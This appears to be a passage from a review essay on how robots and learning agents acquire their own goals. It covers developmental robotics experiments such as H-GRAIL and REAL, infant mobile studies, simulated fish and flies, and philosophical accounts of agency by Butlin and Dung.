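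*A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots* (Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2025) describes H-GRAIL, a robot architecture with four levels. The top level decides whether to look for new goals or practise known ones. The next selects a goal, the third works out which subgoals must come first, and the lowest controls the arm. When H-GRAIL looks for new goals, it picks a starting situation from which exploration has been productive before, and uses its existing skills to set that situation up. For example, a robot that has learned to pick up a cylinder can start exploring with the cylinder already in its gripper, which makes the robot much more likely to drop the cylinder into a box and discover a new goal.

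Romero and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm at a table with a red cylinder, some boxes and buttons that lit up. Six goals were possible, and the robot started with none of them. In each of ten runs, they removed one button halfway through and added another box. H-GRAIL discovered and learned the goals faster than two simpler versions, one that discovered goals only by chance and one that explored deliberately but could not choose where to start. The gap was largest for the two goals that involved putting the cylinder in a box, which required picking it up first.

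The experiment is good evidence that a robot can use one goal to reach another that it could not have represented at the start. It is weaker evidence about perception, because engineers had already divided the table into objects. Although the goals were visual changes, the networks that controlled the arm received the distance to each object, the state of each button and whether the gripper was full.

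The kind of planner that architects use can also draw on GRAIL's skills. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) abstracts planning symbols from skills that M-GRAIL has already learned, whereas a programmer usually writes the symbols first. *Integrating Open-Ended Learning in the Sense-Plan-Act Robot Control Paradigm*, by Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues, combines open-ended learning with a conventional three-layer robot controller in a project for the European Space Agency.

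### IDRA: new interests from old instincts

A designer could also give a robot a few built-in preferences and let it acquire others. Franchi, Mutti and Gini (2016) tried this in *From learning to new goal generation in a bioinspired robotic setup* with IDRA, the Intentional Distributed Robotic Architecture. Its structure is loosely based on three brain areas, but its mechanism is fairly simple.

1. A hard-coded instinct scores what the robot currently senses. In the experiments, the instinct was an attraction to strong colours.
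2. A memory sorts the inputs into categories, and creates a new category when an input is unlike any it has. It stores only inputs that score highly with an instinct or an acquired goal.
3. A goal generator keeps a weight w, between 0 and 1, for each category. If y is how strongly the current input activates a category, the generator updates the weight by

new w = w + η × (y − w × y²),

where η sets the speed of learning. With η at 0.1, y at 0.8 and w at 0.2, the weight rises to about 0.27.

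4. The generator's output is the largest value of y × w across the categories. The robot tends to repeat movements that lead to a high output, and otherwise tries new ones.

Franchi and colleagues tested this on a NAO, a small humanoid robot. They first showed it a board of black shapes, and its gaze wandered over all of them. They then showed it a board that contained only brightly coloured stars, which satisfied its instinct for colour. When they brought back the first board, the robot looked mostly at the black star. Its instinct signal was now low and its goal signal high, so the colour instinct could not explain where it was looking.

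This resembles ordinary conditioning, in which an animal comes to like whatever has accompanied food. Few of the other systems come to value anything new, as this robot did. But its interest in stars was not yet a goal in Elliot and Fryer's sense, because it recognised a star when it saw one without representing a future in which it would see one. In a second experiment, the robot learned to move its arm so that a red toy in its hand came into view. The movement was new, but it served the colour instinct the robot already had.

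As long as y and w are both between 0 and 1, the bracketed term in the formula can't be negative, so a weight can rise but never fall. The robot could keep acquiring interests while it had room for categories, but it could not lose any. Franchi and colleagues acknowledge that IDRA has no way of forgetting.

### Purposes that people give

A robot that chooses its own goals may learn many skills that are useless to people. A kitchen robot, for example, might become expert at sliding spoons under the fridge. Gianluca Baldassarre and colleagues address this problem in their 2024 paper *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* by distinguishing the purpose, which is what people want from the robot, from a "desire", which is the robot's internal representation of that purpose. The desire is general enough to apply in any kitchen, but the robot still has to discover particular goals that satisfy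 it in the kitchen where it works.

If the purpose is to keep the floor clear, the robot would first have to represent that purpose as a desire. It would then explore, form goals such as "ball on shelf" and "ball under table", work out which of them satisfy the desire, and prioritise practising those. The paper identifies a problem at each stage. The desire may not match what the person meant, the robot may connect it to the wrong goals, and several desires may compete. ARTUE's designers handled similar problems with rules and importance scores, but this robot has to discover the candidate goals itself.

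The European Union funded a project to develop machines of this kind, PILLAR-Robots, which partly paid for H-GRAIL. However, the H-GRAIL experiments did not include a human purpose. The robot learned to press buttons and move a cylinder because it was able to, so the experiments don't show how well a human purpose would guide it.

### OaK: features become subproblems

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wants to build in even less knowledge of the world. In 2025 he presented a design called OaK (Options and Knowledge). The designer supplies a reward and general learning procedures, and the agent creates everything else as it runs. The agent would produce its own goals in five steps.

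1. It constructs new features, which are signals that summarise something about its situation. In the room, one of them might become active whenever the lamp is lit.
2. For each useful feature, it sets itself the subproblem of making that feature active.
3. It learns an option, which is a policy together with a rule for when to stop, that solves the subproblem.
4. It learns a model of where the option leads and how much reward it collects on the way.
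5. It plans with these models, so it can consider "light the lamp, then find the ball" without working through every turn of its wheels.

The main reward still counts in a subproblem. The agent scores an attempt by adding the reward along the way, the estimated value of the situation where it stops, and a bonus for the feature. Suppose the bonus for a lit lamp is 2 and the situation where the agent stops has no other value. A route that loses 1 in reward to bumps and energy use scores 1, and a route that loses 3 scores −1, so the agent learns the first route even though both end with a lit lamp.

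Sutton and colleagues have implemented the middle of this sequence. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they gave agents in small grid worlds a set of features, which the agents turned into subproblems, options and models that made planning faster. The first step, in which an agent keeps inventing good features for itself, was still a proposal in 2025. OaK also depends on neural networks that can keep learning indefinitely without losing what they know, which Sutton counted among the unsolved problems. The experiments support the claim that features can become goals, but they do not show that an agent can acquire goals without being given the right features.

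### What the REAL competitions measured

Each of these designs leaves the engineer with less to do, but demonstrations in a world arranged by the same engineers can't show how far a robot would get without their help. The REAL competitions (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning) addressed this problem. A simulated arm with a gripper stands at a table with a shelf and up to three objects, a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. For the first 15 million time steps, about 21 hours of simulated time, it can act freely, with no tasks or rewards. The rules forbid networks that already recognise objects. The organisers then set it 50 tasks. In each, they show it an arrangement of the objects, move them, and give it 50 seconds to put them back. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) compares the two phases to childhood and adulthood.

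The score for each object is

e^(−c × distance from its target),

with c chosen so that an object 10 centimetres away scores 0.25. An object exactly on target scores 1, and one 20 centimetres away scores about 0.06.

The first competition attracted 75 subscribers and produced six finalists, and *REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020) reports that it was very hard. The organisers then built their own series of robots, which *REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) describes as the first to score better than chance.

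In the first phase, a REAL-X robot tries out movements and stores the state of the table before and after each one. In the second phase, it searches its memory for a chain of movements that leads from the current situation to the one it has been shown. No two situations are exactly the same, so the robot needs a threshold for how different they can be and still count as equal. When Cartoni and colleagues set this threshold by hand, the score varied from 0.040 to 0.212 depending on the value they chose. They replaced the hand-set value with a procedure that starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it until the robot finds a plan, which scored 0.216 without any tuning.

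They also tested the effect of removing two more aids: the exact positions of objects and a ready-made movement that sweeps the closed gripper across the table. The scores below are for a single object.

| What the robot starts with | Random actions | Best REAL-X version |
|---|---|---|
| Object positions and ready-made sweep | 0.021 | 0.216 |
| Camera images and ready-made sweep | 0.021 | 0.234 |
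| Camera images and control of its joints | 0.038 | 0.149 |

Replacing the positions with images did not lower performance, because the robot learned a compact description of the images that worked as well as the positions. Replacing the sweep with control of the joints lowered the best score by more than a third. On this scale, an object that always stopped about 14 centimetres from its target would score 0.149, and one that always stopped 24 centimetres away would score 0.038. With control of its joints, the robot could at least reach the shelf, and it learned to push objects off it, but it never learned to put one there.

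Even the hardest version had some built-in help. The program filtered out any part of the image that stayed the same, because its designers assumed that a robot should care only about what it can change. Every movement also began and ended with the arm upright. With two objects and the sweep, the score fell to 0.095, compared with 0.060 for random actions.

A more basic limitation of the competition, for the question of goals, is that the organisers supplied the goals in the second phase. The rules allow a robot to set its own goals in the first phase, but only the second-phase tasks count towards the score. The REAL-X robots set no goals of their own, and moved at random or, in the best version, chose movements that a network predicted would change something. REAL therefore measures whether free exploration gives a robot useful skills. A robot that pursued a wide range of its own goals could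 still do badly if none of them resembled the tests.

In 2021, Michael Laskin and colleagues released the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, in which simulated walkers and a robot arm explore without rewards and then receive rewards for twelve tasks. The eight methods they tested made progress but did not solve the benchmark.

### Whether robots only need a longer childhood

In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2023) consider the developmental approach promising but concede that it has not produced robust adult-level competence. They say its projects usually stop before the "Toddler Barrier", the level of a child of about two who does not yet speak fluently. The later "Reading Barrier" is the point where a system could learn from written material and judge what to trust.

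Their example is a toddler who is stacking blocks when his father walks up to a closet with his arms full of presents. The child gets up and opens the door. To do the same, a robot would have to work out that the father wants to put the presents away, that he needs both arms to hold them, and that his plan will fail without help. The goal of opening the door comes from understanding someone else's goal, and nothing in GRAIL or REAL-X would produce it.

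Developmentalists can reply that their robots have had very little time. A two-year-old has been awake for roughly 7,000 hours, more than 300 times as long as a REAL robot has to explore. The child has also had people to imitate and learn from. REAL deliberately leaves out this help to measure what a robot can learn alone. And if the aim is to reproduce the process of learning, as *Artificial cognition vs. artificial intelligence* argues, it is unfair to judge the early stages by adult standards.

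The point about other people is convincing, and Stefik and Price themselves argue that no individual could learn everything it needs from its own experience. The point about time is harder to accept on present evidence. REAL-X gained most of its score in the first 2,000 movements, less than three hours of simulated time, and had almost stopped improving after about 8,000. The network that predicted changes raised the share of sweeps that hit the object from about one in six to more than half, but the score rose only from 0.222 to 0.234. Cartoni and colleagues conclude that the robot needed different kinds of movement, such as more precise ones. A longer learning period would help only if the robot kept finding new things to practise, as H-GRAIL does on a small scale.

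Language-model agents avoid the Reading Barrier because they are already past it when they start. This makes it harder to argue that a system must go through a childhood of its own before it can come up with varied goals. It does not refute the developmental view, because these agents learned from text written by people who had gone through childhood.

### Removing one part at a time

Researchers could test these claims by removing the five parts from a single robot, one at a time. They would put it in the same room each time, for weeks instead of hours, and record which goals it acquired. In one version, the robot would learn its goal space from images instead of receiving a list of positions, and in another it would learn its own success tests. In the other three, it would select goals at random, control its motors directly, or start with an untrained network in place of a language model.

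The existing experiments each do part of this. Cartoni and colleagues removed aids but measured performance on goals that people had set. Romero and colleagues measured when goals appeared, but removed only parts of the machinery for selecting and discovering them. Combining the two approaches would show, for example, whether the robot still acquires the goal of lighting a lamp when it has to discover how to move its arm.

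Researchers would also have to remove parts in pairs, because one part can make up for the loss of another. A robot that lost its success test might manage well enough if it had a language model to write a new one, but without the language model it might acquire no goals at all. Researchers would also have to try a substitute for each part they removed, to meet McKenney and Ruml's objection to the ARTUE tests.

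Prior knowledge would be the hardest part to vary. Researchers can't delete everything a language model has learned about lamps and leave the rest intact, so they would have to train several models on different selections of text, which is expensive. But the predictions of the two views also differ most here. If the training view is right, the robot with an untrained network should end up with few goals, however long it stays in the room. If the developmental view is right, that robot should acquire goals later but keep acquiring new ones, including some that the robot with the language model never acquires.

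## Whether acquiring goals requires a body and a developmental order

People who want robots to develop as children do usually make two claims. One is that goals must grow out of a body acting on its surroundings and sensing what happens. The other is that abilities must develop in order, from easier to harder, perhaps as senses and limbs mature. Either claim could be true without the other. MAGELLAN, for example, had to master grasping before it could grow a lion, but it had no body, since its world consisted entirely of text. An engineer could also give a robot an adult body from the start and let it practise everything at once. Each claim has a weaker version, in which a body or an order makes goals easier to acquire but isn't required.

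Vernon (2010), in *Enaction as a Conceptual Framework for Developmental Cognitive Robotics*, defends strong versions of both the bodily and the developmental requirement. On his account, a cognitive system must be a physical thing that acts directly on its surroundings. It must also anticipate, because nerve signals are slow and limbs take time to move, so an animal that only reacted would always be late. Nobody could supply in advance all the knowledge that anticipation requires, so the system must develop, which for Vernon means extending both what it can do and how far ahead it can anticipate.

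The argument explains why a creature with a body would need to look ahead. It doesn't show that only a creature with a body would need to, since a program that schedules deliveries also has to deal with delays and incomplete information. Vernon's requirement of a physical body would also exclude the simulated animals in some of the best recent experiments.

### The baby and the mobile

Babies are an obvious source of evidence because they have bodies before they have many goals. In an experiment dating from 1969, a ribbon ties a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, so that kicking moves the mobile. Within minutes, three-month-olds typically kick more. Psychologists traditionally explained this as reinforcement, with the mobile's movement rewarding the kick.

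Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, repeated the experiment with 16 babies aged three to four months and tracked their feet and the mobile in three dimensions, 100 times a second. The mobile hung still for two minutes, and then an experimenter made it turn for two minutes regardless of what the baby did. Next, the ribbon connected one of the baby's feet to the mobile for up to six minutes. Finally, the experimenters detached the ribbon and the mobile stayed still again.

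| Period | Average distance the connected foot moved per minute |
|---|---|
| Experimenter turns the mobile | 6.07 m |
| First minute with the ribbon | 6.42 m |
| Most active minute with the ribbon | 10.12 m |
| After the ribbon comes off | 10.30 m |

When the experimenter turned the mobile, the babies moved 34% less than at the start. They tended to freeze and watch, which counts against the idea that a moving mobile simply stimulates kicking. With the ribbon on, they moved in short bursts and then paused, typically for two or three seconds. Sloan and colleagues think the pauses are informative, because a baby who kicked without stopping could never rule out that something else was turning the mobile.

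The researchers estimated when each baby discovered control by calculating the baby's rate of movement over a sliding one-minute window and finding the moment when that rate was rising fastest. In one boy, this came about 95 seconds after the ribbon was attached. He had been lying fairly still, and then his rate of movement nearly doubled. Later, after another pause, he settled into short, fast kicks that each turned the mobile about twice. Among the babies who met the usual 150% criterion for learning, the average increase was 281% for those whose fastest rise came early, 175% for those whose rise came midway and 151% for those whose rise came late. One girl who met the criterion was still speeding up gradually after six minutes.

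Sloan and colleagues describe the sudden change as a phase transition, like water freezing, in a system that includes the baby and the mobile. The evidence for this is mixed. Physical systems usually fluctuate more as they approach such a transition. Some babies' movements did too, but the boy's became steadier. Three clusters is also a lot to find among at most 16 babies.

They take the continued kicking after the ribbon came off as a sign that the babies expected the mobile to respond and were trying to make it move again. But the 34% drop implies that the babies moved about 9 metres a minute at the start, before anything happened. Their rate at the end was only slightly higher, so some of the kicking may have been a return to normal once the mobile was no longer moving and making them freeze. A baby's most active minute will also be more active than its average minute, even if the baby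 has learned nothing.

### A simulated baby with no idea of causes

In 2018, Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues raised a more general problem. They built a simulated baby, or "babybot", with no representation of cause and effect, and put it in a simulated version of the experiment. It still moved the connected limb more than the others. A simple rule could produce this behaviour, such as repeating whatever movement came just before something changed. Moving the connected limb more therefore can't establish that a baby has a sense of agency, which requires the baby to represent its own action as the cause.

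Quite different mechanisms produce similar behaviour. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) reproduces infants' preference for moving the limb connected to the mobile, using a neural network that predicts the outcomes of its actions. The model also includes exploration, random variation in movement and a preferred level of activity. Fujihira and Taga (2023), in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, treat the gradual differentiation of limb movements as a change in a dynamical system. We cannot tell from the kicking alone which of these models is closest to a real baby.

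Researchers have therefore turned to what happens when the link breaks. A baby who expected to move the mobile should try harder when it stops responding. According to *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, researchers look for an extinction burst, a further rise in movement followed by a fall, but still disagree about what counts as a valid measure of agency in the first months. In *From movement to action*, a follow-up study, Zaadnoordijk's group also recorded babies' brain activity. Babies whose brains showed a response typical of a violated expectation also had a stronger burst in the relevant limb. Agreement between two independent measures is better evidence than kicking alone, but not all the babies showed the brain response. The group concluded that a sense of agency is only beginning to emerge at this age.

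In their Scientific American article *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?*, Sloan and Kelso describe a baby who doubled her activity with the ribbon on but showed no sign of discovering that she controlled the mobile. Her case supports the babybot critique.

Control can involve eye movements instead of kicking. In *Infants in Control*, Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) showed 45 babies aged six to ten months a plain surface that they could "scratch" away with their eyes to reveal a picture. The researchers tested whether babies can flexibly control where they look, as well as whether they react when looking has an effect, and they interpret the results as evidence of agency. Children who cannot move their limbs also come to want things and to pursue them by looking or calling out. So if acquiring goals requires a body, one with very limited movement may be enough.

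### From noticing an effect to wanting it

A baby may know that kicking moves a mobile but not kick in order to move it. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on how babies go from knowing what an action does to acting for that effect. It finds that most of the early signs of goals have a simpler explanation.

| Age | What babies can do | Explanation without a goal |
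|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 months | Choose a lever for its effect, or pull a cloth to bring a toy closer | The sight of the lever or cloth triggers the movement |
| 6 to 10 months | Look towards a picture or video before their own action makes it appear | A simulated baby trained only by reward does the same |
| 9 to 12 months | Repeat an action on hearing a sound it used to produce | The sound triggers the action |
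| About 2 years | Perform an action more often once its result has become more attractive, with the result absent | None of the above |

The last row describes a version of Bouton's test with the rats, except that the experimenters made the outcome more attractive. Children aged 14, 19 and 24 months learned that an action produced an effect. The experimenters then raised the value of that effect for some of the children, and let all of them repeat the action, which no longer produced the effect. Among the 24-month-olds, children whose effect had gained value performed the action more than the others, but the younger groups showed no such difference. In a harder version with two actions, children aged 16 to 27 months could learn both actions and develop a preference for one outcome, but they did not choose the action that produced it, whereas older children did.

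Jacquey and colleagues conclude that children only become capable of truly goal-directed action at about age two. The three-month-old boy who learned to turn the mobile with precise kicks would not qualify, although Sloan and colleagues describe his kicking as goal-directed. This may seem too strict to parents whose 18-month-old stands at a cupboard demanding a biscuit, though the cupboard could be acting as a cue. Younger children might also fail because they can't hold back the action they practised most. Jacquey and colleagues themselves suggest that the improvement with age may depend on better inhibition.

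The order in which babies' abilities appear doesn't show that the earlier ones are necessary for the later ones. Training studies come closer to testing that. In one, three-month-olds who couldn't yet grasp wore Velcro-covered mittens that let them pick up toys. After two weeks of daily sessions, they explored objects with their eyes and mouths more than untrained babies did. In another, babies repeatedly practised arm movements that produced a sound. They went on to make more exploratory movements but did not start reaching earlier. Experience with a body seems to affect how much babies explore, while the timing of some abilities may depend on physical maturation.

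### Releasing the body in stages

Babies also gain control of their limbs gradually. In the studies that Jacquey and colleagues review, two-month-olds with one arm tied to the mobile moved all four limbs more, three-month-olds moved both arms more, and four-month-olds moved only the connected arm. This early lack of precise control might be a limitation that babies have to outgrow, but it might also help them learn.

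The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein proposed that people learning a difficult movement first hold some of their joints stiff and free them later. This order could make learning easier because it leaves fewer postures to try at first. A robot with six joints, each with ten settings, has a million possible postures, but only a hundred if it holds four of the joints still. It can find something that works with two joints and then refine it with the other four.

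In 2002, Max Lungarella and Luc Berthouze tested whether freezing some of a small humanoid robot's joints at first would help it learn to swing like a pendulum. Starting with fewer free joints let the robot explore its possible movements more efficiently. In 2004 they made the physical coupling between the robot and its surroundings more complex and changed nothing else. Freezing the joints once and then freeing them was no longer enough for the best performance, and the robot had to alternate between the two.

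In 2003, Volodymyr Ivanchenko and Robert Jacobs compared six neural networks on simulated movement tasks. The one with the most complete developmental progression did best only on tasks that were relatively difficult to learn. In 2004, Gabriel Gómez and colleagues experimented on a robot with a hand, an arm and cameras, increasing the sharpness of its senses, the number of free joints and the size of its neural network together. It learned to bring objects to the centre of its view faster than a robot that was complex from the start, but the experiment doesn't show which of the three changes mattered.

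In 2011 Josh Bongard evolved controllers for simulated robots that began with eel-like bodies and grew legs during their lifetimes. Over later generations, he gradually removed the eel-like stage. The robots evolved good walking sooner than robots that had legs throughout, and their gaits coped better with disturbances. The improvement came over generations as well as within a lifetime, so it is only indirect evidence about how an individual learns.

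Research on language learning gives the clearest reason to doubt that learners must start simple. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman reported that a neural network could learn an artificial grammar only if it started with simple sentences or a short memory that later grew. Six years later, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that their networks needed neither. As they made the artificial language more like English, starting small hindered learning.

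On this evidence, staging helps with some hard problems but is not always required. The evidence is also more about skills than goals, since the researchers chose the task in every case. The experiments in which robots found their own goals suggest that order also matters because some goals depend on earlier skills, as with H-GRAIL's cylinder and box. These dependencies come from the world, so no one has to schedule them. The fixed timetable for the joystick robot did not work reliably, while on the play mat an order emerged from learning progress alone.

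### A virtual fish and a virtual fly

If animals explore because of a built-in motive, a simulated animal with the right motive and a similar body should behave like the real one, and perhaps its network activity should resemble activity in the real animal's brain. Two studies from Carnegie Mellon University tested this.

Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, modelled how young zebrafish temporarily give up when swimming has no effect. A young zebrafish normally swims forward when the pattern around it moves as if a current were carrying the fish backwards. If experimenters hold its head still and stop the pattern from responding to its swimming, the fish struggles, goes passive for a while, and then tries again. Earlier recordings had shown that cells called astrocytes add up the failed attempts and eventually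 suppress the swimming.

The simulated fish had five joints and a simple visual system. Its motive, which the researchers call 3M-Progress, compares two predictive models. The fish learns one in normal water, where swimming works, and this model then stays fixed. It learns the other in its current situation. If ε is the size of the disagreement between their predictions and ε̂ is a running average of recent disagreement, the reward is

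r = |ε̂ − ε|.

Suppose disagreement is 1 when the fish swims without effect and 0 when it rests. After a long struggle, average disagreement is close to 1, so swimming gives almost no reward and stopping gives a reward of nearly 1. After a long rest, the average is close to 0, so swimming becomes more rewarding. A small penalty for effort also encourages rest.

Simulated fish with the 3M-Progress motive alternated between effort and passivity, as real fish do. Those with four established motives, including rewards for surprise and for learning progress, eventually either swam all the time or stopped completely. When Keller and colleagues paired each recorded brain cell with the most similar unit in the network, the 3M-Progress network accounted for nearly all the variation in the cells' activity that a model could be expected to explain.

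The researchers designed the motive around this behaviour, and the formula above almost guarantees alternation, so the match is less surprising. They also trained the fixed model on a fish that received an ordinary reward for reaching a target and then resting, so the motive depended on earlier experience with a goal that people had set. The brain data covered one brief, highly regular event. The study shows that comparing expected and actual effects is enough to produce the pattern, but not that fish make the same comparison.

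Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, compared 20 existing motives instead of designing one for the purpose. Their data came from nine real fruit flies that each walked on a floating ball in the dark for half an hour. Activity in one region of a fly's brain weakly predicts, 8 to 15 seconds ahead, whether it will turn left or right. The simulated flies all had the same detailed body and a choice of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. Each trained for 50 million decisions, and its only reward came from its motive.

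The best match was a method called DIAYN, short for "Diversity is All You Need". At the start of each training episode, the program gives the fly one of 50 labels, and a second network tries to infer the label from what the fly senses. If q is the probability that this network gives to the correct label, the reward is

r = log q + log 50.

The fly gets no reward when the guess is at chance level (q = 0.02) and a reward of 3.2 when q is 0.5. It therefore learns 50 easily distinguished behaviours, one of which might be continually circling left.

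Nine of the 20 motives produced flies that never turned or turned in only one direction. The table compares how accurately a statistical program could predict the direction of a turn several seconds ahead. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Real flies | DIAYN | Never Give Up, a reward for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| From brain or network activity | 66.5% | 82.1% | 65.4% |
| From movement alone | 60.5% | 74.7% | 66.3% |

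Kutscher and colleagues emphasise that internal activity improved on movement by the same ratio, about 1.1, in DIAYN and the real flies. DIAYN also reproduced the differences between individual flies, some of which turned mostly left and others mostly right. The researchers suggest that each fly may follow a single exploratory strategy, with strategies varying across the population.

This evidence calls for caution. Each motive had only one training run, so luck could have affected the ranking. The raw signals from the simulated fly's body predicted its turns with 79% accuracy, so the network's internal state added only a little. Individual habits could explain much of the rest. One real fly turned left 140 times and right twice, and another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. Always guessing each fly's usual direction would score about 61% on the same scale. Small differences in how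 the experimenters mounted the flies probably contributed to these habits, so some of them may not be strategies.

A match in either study is evidence about motives, but it doesn't show whether an agent needs a body, because neither study included an agent without one. All the simulated flies had the same body, including those that behaved nothing like real flies. No single motive matched both animals, but DIAYN was tested only in the fly study and 3M-Progress only in the fish study. The four established motives that failed to match the fish also failed to match the flies. It is also doubtful that these agents have goals in the psychologists' sense. A DIAYN label makes a fly behave in a recognisable way, but it doesn't represent a future the fly is trying to bring about.

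### Agents that learned from text

Language-model agents are the hardest case for the strong claim about bodies. In Szeider's experiment, agents with no world to act in started research projects, and the agents on the island set themselves targets after reading descriptions of it. These agents also didn't learn in the order a child does. Developers usually shuffle the training text, so simple material doesn't reliably come before difficult material. Training has stages, with imitation before practice on tasks, but they differ from the stages of a baby's development.

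Those who think acquiring goals requires a body reply that these models inherit what humans learned through theirs. A model that has never touched a ball has been trained on many descriptions of balls rolling under furniture and people lying on the floor to get them back. It could learn from these both what tends to happen and what is worth wanting. The goals on the island fit this explanation, since we would expect creatures with hands and feet to build towers and climb.

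The reply is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the strong claim, because if a system can get its goals from a written record, it doesn't need a body of its own, even if the people who wrote the record did. An enactivist could still object that such an agent has nothing at stake, but that objection is separate from the argument about where its knowledge came from. It is still unclear whether the record has to come from creatures with bodies, or whether any large record of goals and attempts to reach them would be enough.

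To test the inheritance reply, researchers could train one model on the records of programs that prove theorems, trade or schedule deliveries, and another on the same amount of human writing. This would work better than deleting every passage about bodies from a model's training text, which would leave little ordinary prose because people "grasp" ideas and "fall behind" with work. Researchers would then need to test both models in a setting where knowledge of bodies gives no advantage, such as a network of abstract symbols the models can rearrange. If the model trained on program records also adopted goals that nobody gave it and kept working towards them, the inheritance reply would be much weaker. If only the model trained on human writing did so, the reply would gain support, though human writing also contains many other things the records lack, including explanations of why people want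 things.

A second comparison would test whether a system has to do the acting itself. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed pairs of kittens to a carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens in the baskets later failed to put out their paws as they approached a surface, while those that had walked behaved normally.

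Researchers could do the same with artificial agents. One would learn by controlling a simulated body. A second would train on a complete recording of the first one's sensations and movements without choosing any of the movements, and a third would receive the same recording with its episodes shuffled. All three would then get control of the body in a new room. If only the first set its own goals there, the acting would have mattered as well as the information it produced. If the first and second set their own goals equally well but the third did not, the order of the episodes would have mattered rather than the acting.

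## What conditions a system must meet to be an agent

On functional accounts of agency, a system is an agent because of how its behaviour comes about, whatever it is made of. The philosopher Patrick Butlin holds one such account. He thinks that agents differ from everything else in how they learn, and that the difference is similar to the one between Held and Hein's two kittens, where only the kitten that walked could change what it saw next. Some machines qualify as agents on functional accounts, but almost none do on the self-maintenance account, which requires a system to sustain itself and to meet norms of its own.

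### Learning from the effects of one's outputs

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) builds on a theory by Fred Dretske. On that theory, a bird that learns to eat red pellets is acting. It has a visual state that correlates with red pellets, and it learned to peck in that state because doing so brought food. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but it does not count as acting because it never learned the connection.

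Butlin objects that these conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing each of its answers with the correct label. Some of its patterns of activity correlate with pandas and cause the output "panda", and it learned this connection because of that correlation. Yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin attributes this to the fact that AlexNet's answers don't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to choose one answer for the sake of a later one.

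A reinforcement learner can. Suppose the ball blocks the robot's way to the lamp switch. The robot gets a reward of 10 when the lamp lights up and nothing for moving the ball. In Q-learning, a common method, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it computes

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there by its current estimates, and γ discounts later rewards. It then adjusts Q(s, a) to remove part of the error. Let γ be 0.9, let all the estimates start at 0, and let the robot correct half the error each time. Its first press of the switch ends the episode and raises the estimate for pressing to 5. The next time it pushes the ball aside, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for pushing rises to 2.25. The robot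 comes to push the ball because of what pushing makes possible, although pushing has never earned anything itself.

On Butlin's view, a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of learning that is sensitive to instrumental value. The learning must use information about how outputs lead from one input to the next and promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

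Under these conditions, a program that finds the best route on a map its programmers supplied is not an agent, because it learned nothing. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best isn't one either, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. A network that learned a game from reward is still an agent after its engineers stop training it, since its moves still result from that learning. But if the engineers train a second network to copy the first one's moves from a list of correct answers, the copy is not an agent, even if the two play identically.

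Butlin defends this last verdict on the grounds that the original makes its moves because such moves led to reward, whereas the copy makes them because they were on the list. That difference is real, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to predict the next move. The requirement that an agent must learn is also open to question, and Butlin largely accepts it from Dretske for the sake of argument. It excludes the traditional chess program, which looks ahead to checkmate using rules that people wrote. The program has a goal in Elliot and Fryer's sense but is not an agent in Butlin's. He accepts that people use "goal" in several ways, but uses it only for a standard of success that a whole system acquires through this kind of learning history.

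Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that we can reasonably describe learners as acting for reasons if they search ahead with a model of their environment. A robot with such a model can represent the fact that the gap by the wall is too narrow, which counts in favour of pushing the ball, and choose accordingly. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this is only the ability to compare expected outcomes. Parts of the human brain make similar calculations when they control a movement, but we don't say that people make every such movement for a reason. Dung thinks that acting for a reason probably requires the ability to think about the reason and to endorse or reject it.

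### Agency in degrees

Dung doubts that a single condition can do all the work people want from the word "agent", and proposes five dimensions instead.

| Dimension | What a system needs |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | At the least, it seeks or maintains certain states, so that describing it as having goals helps to predict it. At a high level, it works out which action has the best expected result. |
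| Autonomy | At the least, it starts behaving without a prompt. At a high level, it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers put in. |
| Efficacy | It affects the world without someone else's help. Acting only in a virtual world gives a low score. |
| Planning | At the least, it has learned to take instrumental value into account. Longer plans give a higher score. |
| Intentionality | It has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. |

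One system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Often neither system does, so the two can't be ranked overall. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores very low on efficacy and high on everything else. A bacterium scores on the first three dimensions but not the last two. A system that lacks even minimal goal-directedness is not an agent.

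Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree is more informative than a yes or no, but the lowest level depends on when it is useful to describe something as having goals. Dung excludes tables and pocket calculators, which don't seek any state, and includes chess engines. Dung also includes language models that have only learned to predict text, on the grounds that we predict them best by attributing to them the goal of accurate prediction. A thermostat, which brings a room back to 20 degrees whenever someone opens a window, seems to qualify as well. Dung maintains that the patterns that make such descriptions useful exist whether or not anyone notices them. That may be right, but it would place many control devices at the lowest level.

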